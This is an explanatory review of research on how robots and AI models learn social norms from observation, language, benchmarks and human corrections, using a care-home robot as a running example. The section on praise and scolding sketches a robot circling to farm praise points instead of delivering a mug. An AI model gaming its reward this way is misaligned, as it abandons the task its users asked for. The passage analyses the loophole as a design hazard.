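A robot can learn what people want from the state of a room, even if it arrives after everyone has left. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that people have usually been acting in a room for a long time before a robot enters it, so the state of the room reflects their preferences. In their main example, a robot is told only to cross a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Since the vase is intact, although it would have been easy to knock over, people must have been walking around it, and the robot should too.

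The robot simulates the past to calculate, for each candidate reward function, how likely people with those preferences would have been to leave the room as it is now. Suppose people have crossed the room 50 times. If they didn't care about the vase and each crossing had a 10% chance of breaking it, the chance that it would still be whole is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If they were careful and the risk was 1% each time, the chance is about 60%. The intact vase is therefore over 100 times more likely if people care about it.

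An intact vase in a corner that nobody passes would be almost no evidence of what people want, because it would have survived whether or not they cared about it. The robot must also know roughly how long people have been in the room and how their actions affect it. These conditions make some of the care home's norms easier to infer than others. Mugs that people always return to the same named hooks are good evidence of ownership, but walking through a conversation leaves no trace. And a sink full of dirty mugs does not mean that people want the mugs there.

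### Robots among pedestrians

Researchers have applied these methods most extensively to social navigation, or moving among people in corridors, streets and other shared spaces. Some of the data comes from people walking. *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (2023) introduced a portable set of sensors that people wear while walking in public. Other data comes from people driving robots, which is more relevant if bystanders treat robots and people differently. *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains much more of this robot-driving data than SCAND.

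| | SCAND | ACME |
|---|---|---|
| Robot recordings | 8.7 hours | 29.4 hours |
| Places | one campus in Texas | eight sites in five countries |
| Tags for passing a group in conversation | 38 | 1,854 |
| Tags for crossing a queue | 6 | 328 |

The counts are not strictly comparable because ACME consists of many short trips and SCAND of 138 longer ones. Still, a network trained on SCAND would have very few queues to learn from. Neither set of tags records whether the people in the group or queue minded.

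SCAND's drivers walked about two metres behind the robot, so passers-by may have been reacting to the driver as well. ACME's drivers mostly kept as far away as they safely could, to make the robot seem autonomous. The exceptions were suitcase-shaped robots guided by hand, which supplied over a third of ACME's hours. At some sites the drivers could also make the robot say "excuse me".

Norms also vary by country. Marpally and colleagues note that people tend to walk on the right in the United States, Spain and Germany, and on the left in Singapore, Japan and India, so a robot that learned in Austin would keep to the wrong side in Tokyo. The ACME dataset covers several countries but few kinds of places. Seven of its eight sites are university campuses and the eighth is a science museum, so none is much like a care home.

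Researchers mostly judge a robot's social behavior by its distance from people. *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) covers 85 papers, 46 of which reported at least one social measure. The four most common were the minimum distance to a person, the share of the trip spent outside people's personal space, a penalty for entering that space, and the risk of collision. Only 16 papers asked people who had been around the robot what they thought, and only 6 of those also compared the robot's algorithm with one from other researchers.

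A robot can score well on distance and still be rude. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026), for example, counts a robot as compliant whenever it is more than 0.5 metres from everyone. If the two residents moved their chairs to 1.6 metres apart, a robot half a metre wide could drive between them while they talked, with 55 centimetres to spare on each side, and score 100%. The study also measures whether the robot yields to people in front of it, which is closer to a norm. A review by Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues (2025), *Social robot navigation*, lists 26 measures in use, none of which counts interrupted conversations.

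The same review compared navigation methods in six simulated settings, including a doorway, a corridor and an intersection. Learned methods generally did better than traditional ones, especially in doorways, where people and robots have to coordinate. Behavioural cloning did well in open spaces but struggled in tight ones, which is discouraging for a care home. However, the cloned policy had learned from 35,000 successful runs of another program, not from people, so the result is evidence about cloning as a technique but little evidence of how well human demonstrations convey norms. Alyassi and colleagues add that few navigation algorithms account for social groups, and they recommend learning norms from large recordings of crowds.

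Two systems from late 2026 suggest that robots do not yet usually learn norms by watching people. *SoGuDiff* (2026) trains a robot on demonstrations, but it generates them using a cost function built on known conventions. *RANGER* (2026) improves its policy through practice in simulation with hand-designed objectives, and leaves learning norms from human behaviour to future work. Its simulated pedestrians don't fully react to the robot, so the robot gets little experience of people stepping aside, hesitating or negotiating over who goes first.

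### What watching leaves open

Considerate people usually leave a margin, so their behaviour seldom shows where the boundary is. If every nurse passes residents at 1.5 metres, a robot cannot tell whether 1.2 metres would be fine or rude. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) measured the boundary directly in *CALM* by letting 41 seated people press a button to stop an approaching humanoid robot. With its arms down, the robot could come within 88 centimetres before a fifth of them would have stopped it. With its arms stretched forward, the figure was 147 centimetres. Part of the difference is the length of the arms, but recordings of nurses would not have revealed either number. Guo and colleagues suggest including bad examples among the demonstrations as another remedy. Someone then has to label them as bad, or the robot has to notice when other people object.

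Demonstrators also break norms, and a robot that maximises reward can exaggerate their habits. If people go around the conversation 60% of the time, the inferred penalty for cutting through is 3 + ln(60/40), or 3.4, and the robot always goes around. If they do so 40% of the time, the penalty is 2.6 and the robot always cuts through. A slightly busier month for the staff could therefore switch the robot from one behaviour to the other. The robot has again learned the descriptive norm rather than the injunctive one.

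Researchers can choose the demonstrators carefully, as Karnan and colleagues did. This helps, but the robot then learns the researchers' idea of good manners. Even people trying to be considerate disagree. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), 54 people picked the path that suited both their own habits and social norms, and their choices in the same scene varied. Robots can also learn from imperfect demonstrations. Alyassi and colleagues describe a method called D-REX, which trains a policy to imitate the demonstrators, adds increasing amounts of random noise to its actions, and learns a reward function that scores the less noisy versions higher. This can correct for clumsiness, because noise makes clumsiness worse, but not for a bad habit that all the demonstrators share.

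A fundamental objection to this approach is that an observer can't work out what people want from their actions alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) divide a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is the process that turns her wants into actions, mistakes included. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a visitor who walks through a conversation may not mind interrupting, or she may mind a great deal but not have noticed the people talking.

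The maximum-entropy formula also predicts nine detours in ten under the absurd assumption that people love interruptions and long walks, with every cost turned into a benefit of the same size, but tend to choose whatever they like least. The prediction is the same because reversing both the rewards and the way people choose between them leaves every probability unchanged.

Preferring simpler explanations probably wouldn't rule out such stories. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the visitor is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does. A true account of a person's real wishes and biases is probably more complicated, so a preference for simplicity would favor the absurd explanation.

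The theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people plan, but in practice every observer assumes something. Maximum-entropy learning assumes that people are more likely to choose better paths, which is enough to rule out the visitor who loves interruptions and always chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can solve the problem, but argue that they must come from something other than the behaviour and that a wrong one will distort the result. Treating the emergency trips as random slips was one such wrong assumption.

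A robot might learn how people err by watching them do tasks where it already knows their goal. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Learning how people plan worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but it required an approximate planner, which lost more accuracy than the learning gained.

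The objection is somewhat less damaging for norms than for private preferences. A robot that only has to fit into the same lounge doesn't need to know why people go around. Ziebart and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, a learner whose expected feature counts match the observed ones does as well as the demonstrators, whatever their true weights are. The ambiguity matters when the furniture moves, when the robot goes to another building, or when it should behave better than the people it watched.

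A robot can also learn from behaviour other than walking, such as apologies. If a nurse cuts through a conversation and mutters "sorry", the apology is evidence that she broke a norm, while her path alone is not. The theorem still applies, because an apology is behaviour too and the robot must assume that people apologise for breaches. But that assumption is much safer than any about how well people plan a walk across a lounge.

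## Learning norms from language

A robot can learn about a norm only indirectly from an apology. Staff can also state the norm directly, as in "don't walk between people who are talking", which settles a question that hundreds of recorded trips through the lounge might leave open. But nobody has time to state every norm, so a robot may also rely on a large model that learned norms from the text and images in its training data. When people teach a robot in words, the hard part is getting it to understand the sentence. A model that learned norms in training can usually state one when asked, but often fails to apply it when nobody mentions it.

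### Being told

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) presents a system that learns norms from single sentences. It stores each norm in a frame with four slots: the behaviour, the context, an evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and a prevalence (from "continuously" down to "never"). A parser turns the sentence into logical statements, using a knowledge base of everyday actions and places. The system then applies hand-written rules to find wording that evaluates a behaviour or indicates how common it is, and fills in the slots. The rules also help with ambiguous words. In "You can run in the park", "run" could describe flowing water, but the rules require something a person does, so the system drops that meaning.

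| Sentence | What the system records |
|---|---|
| "You should not steal." | evaluation: impermissible |
| "Walk in the hallway." | evaluation: obligatory |
| "You can eat on the bus." | evaluation: optional |
| "People often cry at funerals." | prevalence: often |

The system interprets "can" to mean that the behaviour is optional, because a speaker who thought it was a duty would have said "should". A frame counts as an injunctive norm if the behaviour is obligatory or impermissible, and as a descriptive norm if people do it often or continuously. Each frame has separate slots for evaluation and prevalence, so it can record both that staff often cut between residents and that they shouldn't.

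People will also tell the robot conflicting things about a norm. The system assigns a belief mass of 0.9 to the value each sentence states, leaves 0.1 uncommitted, and combines the sentences using Dempster's rule. In one example, a bus driver and a sign permit eating on the bus, two friends forbid it, and a stranger recommends it. The system ends up evenly split, with a belief of about 0.47 that eating is optional, 0.47 that it is impermissible, and 0.04 that it is obligatory.

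The same method handles a narrow majority badly. If two residents forbid the robot to take mugs from the top shelf, their combined mass is 0.99 for "forbidden", with 0.01 uncommitted. A third resident then says it may take them. "Forbidden" gets 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, "optional" gets 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and 0.001 stays uncommitted. Dividing by their total, 0.109, gives a belief of 0.91 in "forbidden". With 51 residents against and 50 in favour, the belief is still about 0.91, because the opposing statements cancel and leave roughly the effect of one unopposed instruction. The system accepts a norm when the midpoint of its interval is at least 0.9, so it would treat this nearly even split as a settled rule. The weighted average that Sarathy and colleagues used would give an interval around one half for the same split.

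Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that stated a norm, some adapted from etiquette books, and 135 that did not, such as "Karli yelled in the library". It recognised all 100 and wrongly found a norm in 4 of the others. It also correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. But the sentences were short and simple, and hand-written rules will miss many ordinary ways of saying the same thing. The system also had no way to reject a bad norm, a problem Olson later addressed with moral axioms.

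People often don't state a norm directly. Someone who minds being interrupted may only remark that it's hard to have a conversation in the room. To learn from that remark, a robot needs to know the norms for interpreting indirect speech. Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, write these norms as rules that link an utterance and a context to an intention, each with its own evidence interval. In their example, "I could use some water" almost certainly means "bring me some" when a customer says it to a waiter, but it may only mean that the speaker is thirsty when one person says it to another at a gym.

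Wen and colleagues gathered their evidence from people's interpretations rather than from stated rules. They had 163 people write down what requests such as "Could I have some noodles?" might mean. Another 37 people imagined being a waiter or not, in a restaurant or at a friend's house, and picked the meanings that fitted. This approach suits stock phrases that many people use in the same way, but not a resident's grumble about the lounge. A spoken correction in the middle of a task is easier to interpret, since the robot's last action is a good clue to what the speaker objects to.

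### What models absorb from text and images

Large models can recognise that a sentence states a norm without hand-written rules, and they do well on direct questions about norms. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested five models on text and images in which people followed or broke five norms. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 98.75% of the time on text and 92.5% on images. The models were weaker on metanorms, which are norms about enforcing other norms.

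Researchers have also compiled norms for models to learn from or look up. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the largest collection covered here, with about 155,000 norms. GPT-3, an early large language model, suggested roles and behaviours for 129 settings such as restaurants and elevators. Crowdworkers in the United States then described the circumstances in which each behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Starting from the behaviour led them to describe exceptions that people rarely mention. For example, a robot that knew only that it is usually fine to drink soda while working, and fine for a waiter to drink soda, would wrongly conclude that a waiter may drink soda while actively working.

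When Ziems and colleagues had other people check a sample of the entries, the checkers judged only 55% fully correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in what people knew. One annotator knew of a Cambodian New Year tradition of honouring ancestors, while another marked the behaviour as unexpected.

NormBank's labels also merge the descriptive and injunctive norms that Olson and Forbus kept apart, a problem that better annotators wouldn't fix. "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what people will very probably do, and "unexpected" covers both what people forbid and what they hardly ever do. Taking a mug with someone's name on it and walking backwards through the lounge would both count as unexpected.

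*EgoNormia* (2025) tests whether models can apply norms to what they see. It consists of 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of everyday activities, and a model must pick both the right action and the right justification. The best model scored 54%, compared with 92.4% for people. On a more carefully checked set of 200 questions, the best score was 65%. Most of the models' mistakes were in reasoning about norms rather than perceiving the scene. As models improved, a larger share of their mistakes were about which of two norms should take priority.

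Giving GPT-4o the five most similar scenes from the rest of the collection as examples raised its score on a held-out set of questions from 39.8% to 49.2%. Randomly chosen scenes raised it only to 41.3%, so most of the benefit came from choosing similar ones.

However, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *NoRA* that people often disagreed with the official answers. In one video, the person wearing the camera is mowing a lawn. The official answer is to rake up the clippings, but that comes after mowing and does nothing to protect anyone near the mower. This disagreement is a little hard to reconcile with the human score of 92.4%. One explanation is that people can pick the best option on a list even when they wouldn't do any of them.

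Li and colleagues instead had models propose actions from scratch and support them with visible facts and reasons. The models were better at describing a scene than at working out the range of sensible actions. GPT-5.2, the highest scorer of 12 models, scored 0.42 out of 1 for matching the human-reviewed facts and 0.37 for matching the reasonable actions. The gap was wider for a smaller model, Qwen3-VL 30B, which scored 0.40 and 0.28.

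People didn't match the reference answers closely either. When three people each named one action for 30 of the videos, their average match was 0.26. They had different instructions and fewer videos than the models, so this doesn't show that the models did better. But the low match does show that a scene often allows several reasonable actions. Even the annotators, who had detailed instructions, agreed at only 0.61 on which action to choose.

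### When nobody mentions the norm

In all of these tests, researchers ask models about appropriate behaviour in some way, but a resident who wants a mug just asks for the mug. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models ordinary errands and checked whether they followed norms that nobody had mentioned.

Zhao and colleagues built 550 simulated first-person scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. The model receives an image, a second image with the objects numbered, a goal and a fixed list of actions, and it replies with a sequence of actions. In one task, the agent is visiting a friend who asks for help finding a ball, which is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. The agent can say where the ball is or walk in and take it. Either achieves the goal, but only the first respects the norm. The researchers checked that every scene had a solution that achieved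 the goal and respected the norm. They scored only the actions and ignored the model's explanations.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene with no hint, with a broad hint such as "please follow traffic rules", and with the rule itself, such as a reminder to use the crosswalk. This gave 1,650 trials in each of the three conditions. With no hint, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They reached the goal but broke the norm in 779 of these trials, almost half.

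| Hint | Norm compliance | Joint success | Followed the norm but missed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% | 4.4% |
| Broad category | 43.9% | 34.5% | 9.4% |
| The rule itself | 63.8% | 50.6% | 13.2% |

The models did much worse than average on some tasks. With no hint, they stayed out of the bedroom in 0.7% of trials, and stating the rule raised this to 71.3%. They never put the mop back after cleaning the floor and never washed the bowl after eating, although they finished the errand itself more than 60% of the time. Many people would also leave the bowl for later. The test design may account for part of both zeros, because a trial ends when the model judges the task complete, and tidying up comes afterwards.

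To find out what the models were missing, Zhao and colleagues kept Gemini 3 Pro as the planner and tried more kinds of hint:

| Hint given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal achieved | Norm compliance | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Broad category | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Hint written by NormPredictor | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
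| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The descriptions gave facts without stating a rule. The description for crossing the road mentioned that a marked crossing was visible, but not that the agent should use it.

NormPredictor is a small vision-language model that uses an image of the scene and the goal to write a short hint for the planner. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 1,100 artificial images, each with a two-sentence description that GPT-5.4 wrote with the relevant norm in its prompt. NormPredictor was not given the norm, but identified the right one in 67.3% of the test scenes. When it wrote hints from the goal alone, the planner's joint success fell to 15.8%, lower than with no hint.

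This is a promising result for a small model, but the training images covered the same 11 tasks as the test, so NormPredictor may have learned to recognise 11 specific norms rather than norms in general. Correct hints also did not guarantee success. In the bedroom task, its hints were right 94% of the time, but the planner found the ball and respected the norm in only 16% of trials.

### Knowing a norm and noticing that it applies

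Zhao and colleagues conclude that the planner errs mainly because it misses the facts that make a norm relevant, and less because it hasn't learned the norm. The best evidence is that the planner complied with norms almost as often when given a description of the facts (67.1%) as when given the rule (70.4%). The description contained no rule, so the planner must have supplied one itself. The broad hints also support this conclusion, since "follow traffic rules" is useful only to a model that has already learned some.

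The failure of the retrieved norms is weaker evidence, because nobody checked whether the five norms were relevant to the scene, and many NormBank entries are doubtful. Retrieval did help in *EgoNormia*, where the model received examples from similar scenes. The comparison therefore shows that this way of looking up norms hardly helped, but better-chosen norms could still help a good deal.

The descriptions also weren't entirely neutral. The bedroom task's description included the instruction "to consider whether you should enter", which is close to stating the norm. This can't explain the whole effect, because even if the planner followed the norm in all 50 bedroom scenes, it must also have done so in about 64% of the other 500, compared with at most 24% when it had no hint. A subtler problem is that a person who knew the norm chose which facts to include in every description. For example,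 mentioning that a meal will dirty the bowl and that there is a sink nearby comes close to asking someone to wash up.

So the descriptions may have helped more by identifying what mattered than by showing the planner things it couldn't see. This would fit the finding in *EgoNormia* that models usually perceive the scene well enough but reason badly about it. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gave eight language models written cases padded with irrelevant details and asked them to list the morally relevant features. The padding often changed how many features they listed, but the content stayed much the same. Models can apparently pick out what matters in a text when asked. NormAct didn't ask them to, so the weakness may lie more in starting to look for norms than in finding them.

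Real places add difficulties of a more basic kind. The scenes in NormAct are artificial, and the planner gets a numbered map of the objects in view. Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav-SUB*, asked models 4,968 questions about 60 crowded scenes from SCAND, the recordings of considerate driving in Texas. The questions covered where people were, how they were moving and whether they were interacting with the robot. People disagreed about many of the answers, so Munje and colleagues measured how likely a model was to agree with a randomly chosen respondent:

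| Who or what answered | All questions | Positions | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 74% | 71% | 76% |
| Simple rules applied to tracked positions | 64% | 57% | 71% |
| Best model overall (OpenAI's o4-mini) | 62% | 54% | 66% |
| Average individual | 60% | 56% | 62% |

The model did slightly better than a typical individual but worse than some hand-written rules about positions. Its gap with the most common human answer was largest on questions about where people were, and better spatial reasoning also led to better answers about interactions. In another experiment, extra information about the scene made models choose paths closer to those of the human drivers, much as the descriptions helped in NormAct. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores are a poor guide to how current ones would do. But a robot that misjudges which way two people are facing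 will have trouble noticing that they are in conversation, even if it knows many norms.

### Following the norm and forgetting the errand

Zhao and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures in NormAct by cause. As the hints became more explicit, failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% of all trials with no hint to 12.5% with the rule stated, while failures to balance the norm against the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. The language model's labels are approximate, since a person who could see them while checking agreed with only 97 of 120. But the scores, which don't depend on the labels, show the same trend, with the share of trials in which a model followed the norm and missed the goal tripling from 4.4% to 13.2%.

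The clearest case is a task in which the agent is lost and has to ask for directions. Some of the people nearby are talking to each other and one is free. When the instruction included a reminder not to interrupt conversations, norm compliance rose from 68.7% to 92.7%, but joint success fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of the trials with the reminder, the models interrupted nobody but never asked the person who was free. Designers who measured only norm compliance would likewise count a care-home robot as improved if it stopped bothering residents, even if it also stopped bringing them their mugs.

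NormAct also simplifies the problem by designating one norm for each scene, so a plan can break another norm and still get full marks, and whoever writes a hint always knows which norm to hint at. In the lounge, one person may be talking, another asleep and a third waiting for help, and the videos in NoRA suggest that even people would disagree about what to do first. Some tasks in NormAct overlap with the law, but this matters less. Without road crossing, the most obvious overlap, norm compliance would be about 23% with no hint and 66% with the rule stated, so the pattern would be slightly stronger.

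All three developers have since released newer models, which may well follow more norms unprompted, so the percentages are best read as results for mid-2026 models. For the newer models, it is more useful to measure how much a reminder changes what a model does.

### Constitutions for robots

If reminders work, developers could write them in advance. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explores this with constitutions, or sets of written principles meant to guide a robot's behaviour. The best-known precursor is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story. In order of priority, they require a robot not to harm people, to obey orders and to protect itself.

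The Google DeepMind researchers generated constitutions automatically and tested them on ASIMOV, a benchmark for semantic safety, which covers dangers that a robot can avoid only if it understands what is in front of it. They also developed automatic ways to amend a constitution. The amendments tended to make the rules more general and could bring the resulting answers closer to the benchmark's, whether people or software had written the original rules.

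A more general rule covers more situations, but the robot still has to recognise when it applies, which is where models struggled in NormAct. Even when Zhao and colleagues gave them a broad hint matched to the task, models stayed out of the bedroom in only 16.7% of trials. A constitution presents all its principles at once without indicating which one matters at the moment, so models given one could easily do worse. Very specific rules avoid this difficulty, but there are too many to write. Even NormBank's 155,000 entries wouldn't include one care home's norm about its top shelf.

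The focus on safety also leaves out most manners, since nobody is injured when a robot takes the wrong mug or drives between people who are talking. Asimov's laws would even favour the rude version of the errand, because the robot must obey the resident's order unless doing so would harm a person. It could take the 5-metre path, pick up the mug with someone else's name on it, and comply with all three laws.

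## Learning from being corrected

If a robot cut through a conversation and came back with someone else's mug, a resident would probably object. She might push the robot aside, scold it or tell it to go around. Each of these is a correction, a deliberate signal that the robot should have acted differently. Robots are corrected after making mistakes, which they would seldom see considerate nurses make. Corrections also show how people want a robot to behave, which may differ from how they want a nurse to behave. But the robot still has to work out which part of its behaviour the person minded.

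### Pushing the robot

Robots that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common method, a robot arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path once the person lets go. Someone who wants it to carry a mug closer to the table has to hold it down the whole way. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argue that people often push a robot on purpose, so a push is evidence that the robot's reward function is wrong.

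Their robot estimates the path the person wants by bending its planned path in the direction of the push. It then compares the features of the two paths and adjusts its weights. Written for costs, which the robot tries to keep low, the update is:

new cost weights = old cost weights − step size × (features of the corrected path − features of the original path)

The robot raises the penalty on anything the corrected path contains less of than the original, and lowers it on anything the corrected path contains more of. The formula uses a version of the maximum-entropy assumption, that people tend to push towards paths they value more but avoid pushing harder than they need to. The robot updates these penalties and replans throughout the push, so it can finish the same task differently.

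Suppose the care-home robot starts with a cost of 1 per metre and 0 per interruption, and a resident pushes it from the 5-metre path onto the 8-metre detour. The corrected path has 3 more metres and 1 fewer interruption. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are:

cost per metre = 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7

cost per interruption = 0 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.1

The resident wanted the robot to stop interrupting, but it has mostly learned that distance matters less. The table shows what happens if she has to repeat the correction. Each push counts as one update.

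| Pushes so far | Cost per metre | Cost per interruption | Total cost of short path | Total cost of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1.6 |

After four pushes the robot goes around, but mainly because it now treats every metre it travels as a benefit, so in an empty lounge it would take the longest route it could find. An engineer could stop penalties from falling below zero, but the robot would then be indifferent to distance, which nobody asked for either.

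Bajcsy and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this problem, because the arm had only one weight to learn in each task. Ten people corrected an arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They pushed less hard and for less time when the arm learned from their pushes than when it merely gave way. They also rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other, but did not find it more predictable.

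### Changing one thing at a time

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) assume that a person pushing a robot means to change only one feature at a time. The robot therefore updates only the feature that the push changed most.

This requires comparable units. In raw numbers, the push changed distance by 3 and interruptions by 1, so the robot would pick distance and learn only the wrong lesson. Losey and colleagues therefore put all features on a common scale first. An engineer could divide each change by the largest value likely on one trip. If those values are 30 metres and 2 interruptions, the changes become 0.1 and 0.5, and the robot correctly picks interruptions. If they are 10 metres and 4 interruptions, the changes become 0.3 and 0.25, and the robot picks distance again. The engineer no longer has to decide how bad an interruption is, but the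 choice of scale can still affect which lesson the robot learns.

In simulation, Losey and colleagues modelled a clumsy person who tended to pull a robot arm towards herself while lowering it. She had to correct the arm 5.2 times on average when it updated every feature, and 3.6 times when it updated only one at a time. Twelve people then taught a real arm how high to hold a cup and how far to tilt it. When the arm started out wrong about both, updating one feature at a time gave more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, this method disturbed the tilt less but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks the arm made fewer updates in the wrong direction with this method, but people's corrections took just as much time and force.

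The method can't help if the feature that matters isn't on the robot's list. A resident may push the robot because it is blocking the television, but a robot that represents only distance and interruptions will attribute the push to one of those. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have the robot check whether a push would be a sensible way to achieve any objective it can represent. If not, the robot learns little from the push. This reduced unintended learning in a study with a physical robot arm, but the robot still wouldn't learn to avoid blocking the television.

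In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2024) train a neural network, without a fixed list of objectives, to score the person's corrected path higher than similar paths nearby. The network can learn objectives that nobody anticipated, but it would be hard to tell whether it had learned to avoid conversations or to avoid narrow gaps.

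### A push with a reason

People often explain themselves while they push. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to infer from their words which features the push was about. The model also suggests how much to change each weight, with a confidence level. The suggestion largely determines the update when confidence is high, but the push counts for more when the words are vague. Weights for features the person didn't mention barely change.

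Say the resident pushes the robot onto the detour and tells it, "You're interrupting them." The language model might output a suggested increase of 4 in the penalty for interrupting. If the robot gives that suggestion the same weight as its old estimate of 0, the penalty rises to about 2, while the penalty per metre stays close to 1. A second correction like this would raise the penalty for interrupting above 3, enough for the robot to choose the detour to avoid interrupting people.

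Abi Nader and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator where avoiding a traffic cone meant driving through a puddle. Its error on their measure, where 0 is perfect, was 0.08, compared with 0.59 for steering corrections alone and 0.30 for using the words only to choose which features to update.

Learning from words alone worked about as well as the combined method in simulation, but not when 15 people steered. They said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't match any feature on the list. One person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle by mistake, and the combined method avoided learning the wrong lesson from the steering. Participants ranked the combined method above both alternatives, although they didn't find it significantly easier to use.

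### Praise and scolding

A resident who can't reach the robot may just call out "good" or "bad robot". She means her praise as a message that the robot did the right thing, and adding it to the reward as points can create a loophole. Suppose she praises the robot whenever it turns away from a conversation, and the robot counts this as 3 points. If it loses 1 point per metre and can circle back and turn away again by driving 2 metres, it gains a point with each lap and may never deliver the mug. Malle and colleagues gave no reward for complying with norms, to avoid this kind of loophole.

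People's praise also depends on what they expect. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues built a learning method called COACH around this idea. As Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, COACH came with evidence that people can judge an action by its advantage, which is how much better it is than what the learner would do on average. Suppose a resident values the detour at 2 and the path through the conversation at −0.2, as in the earlier example with a penalty of 5.2. Her feedback would then change with the robot's habits:

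| Robot's current habit | Feedback for going around | Feedback for interrupting |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupts nine times in ten | +1.98 | −0.22 |
| Goes around nine times in ten | +0.22 | −1.98 |

If the resident praises the robot less for going around because she has come to expect it, a robot that treats feedback as reward would conclude that going around had lost most of its value. If she stops praising it altogether, the robot may go back to the short path. A robot that treats feedback as a message about its current behaviour would take her silence to mean that nothing needs to change.

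Hsiung and colleagues at Brown University built a learner that accepts both scores and instructions. It moves around a grid of 50 coloured squares and must reach a goal without entering squares of a prohibited colour, which represent rooms it should stay out of. The learner estimates a reward for each of five colours. When the teacher names the right action, the learner adjusts its estimates to make that action more likely. A score instead leads it to make its last action more or less likely, in proportion to the score. Because the learner treats scores as evidence about the reward, it has no reason to move in circles to collect praise.

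All the teachers were simulated. The learner did best with a mixture of about 70% instructions and 30% scores, which combined frequent success with few violations. More instruction tended to reduce violations and more scoring tended to increase success, but the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

The type of scoring mattered more. One teacher compared the latest action with ideal behaviour and penalised violations immediately. Learners that gave enough weight to future rewards reached the goal and broke few rules. Another teacher scored actions by their long-term advantage over the learner's current behaviour. With this teacher, learners that gave future rewards more weight reached the goal but broke many rules, while those that gave them less weight broke few rules but hardly ever reached the goal. Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to the learner misinterpreting each score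 as a judgement of its most recent action alone.

This is a problem for the system because the COACH evidence suggests that people can give feedback relative to the learner's behaviour. Accepting both instructions and scores still seems sensible, since earlier experiments by two of the Brown researchers found that most people mix them. But the good results came from teachers whose scoring suited the learner, and real residents may not score that way.

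### Telling the robot what to do instead

An instruction can name the right behaviour, but the robot may not know the words. Appelgren and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, built a simulated agent that stacks blocks without knowing the rules or what any colour word means. When it makes a mistake, a teacher points and tells it, for example, "No, put red blocks on blue blocks." The correction could mean that every red block must sit on a blue one, or that every blue block must have a red one on top. Because a correction must conflict with what the agent just did, the agent can use the tower and the pointing to work out which rule is more likely and which blocks are probably red.

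This agent made fewer mistakes than one that used only the "no" and the pointing, over 50 rounds on each of four sets of rules. Its advantage was greater when three rules all involved red, because it could reuse the word. It also ended up with rules a person could read, whereas the other agent used 25 rules to describe a single one. However, the simulated teacher was always honest and correct, and objected to every mistake.

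Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. These models can handle far more words, but many fail to act on new instructions once they have started a task. In *Heed*, Yardımcı (2026) replaced the instruction partway through simulated tasks with another that was possible in the same scene. One model, GR00T N1.7, completed the new task in 96 of 2,160 attempts, and in 44 of those it finished the old task first. Another, π0.5, completed the new task in 18 of 2,160. GR00T switched to the new task about a third of the time if the instruction came a tenth of the way through, but less than 5% of the time from a quarter of the way on. A resident who speaks up as the robot reaches her conversation would probably be too late.

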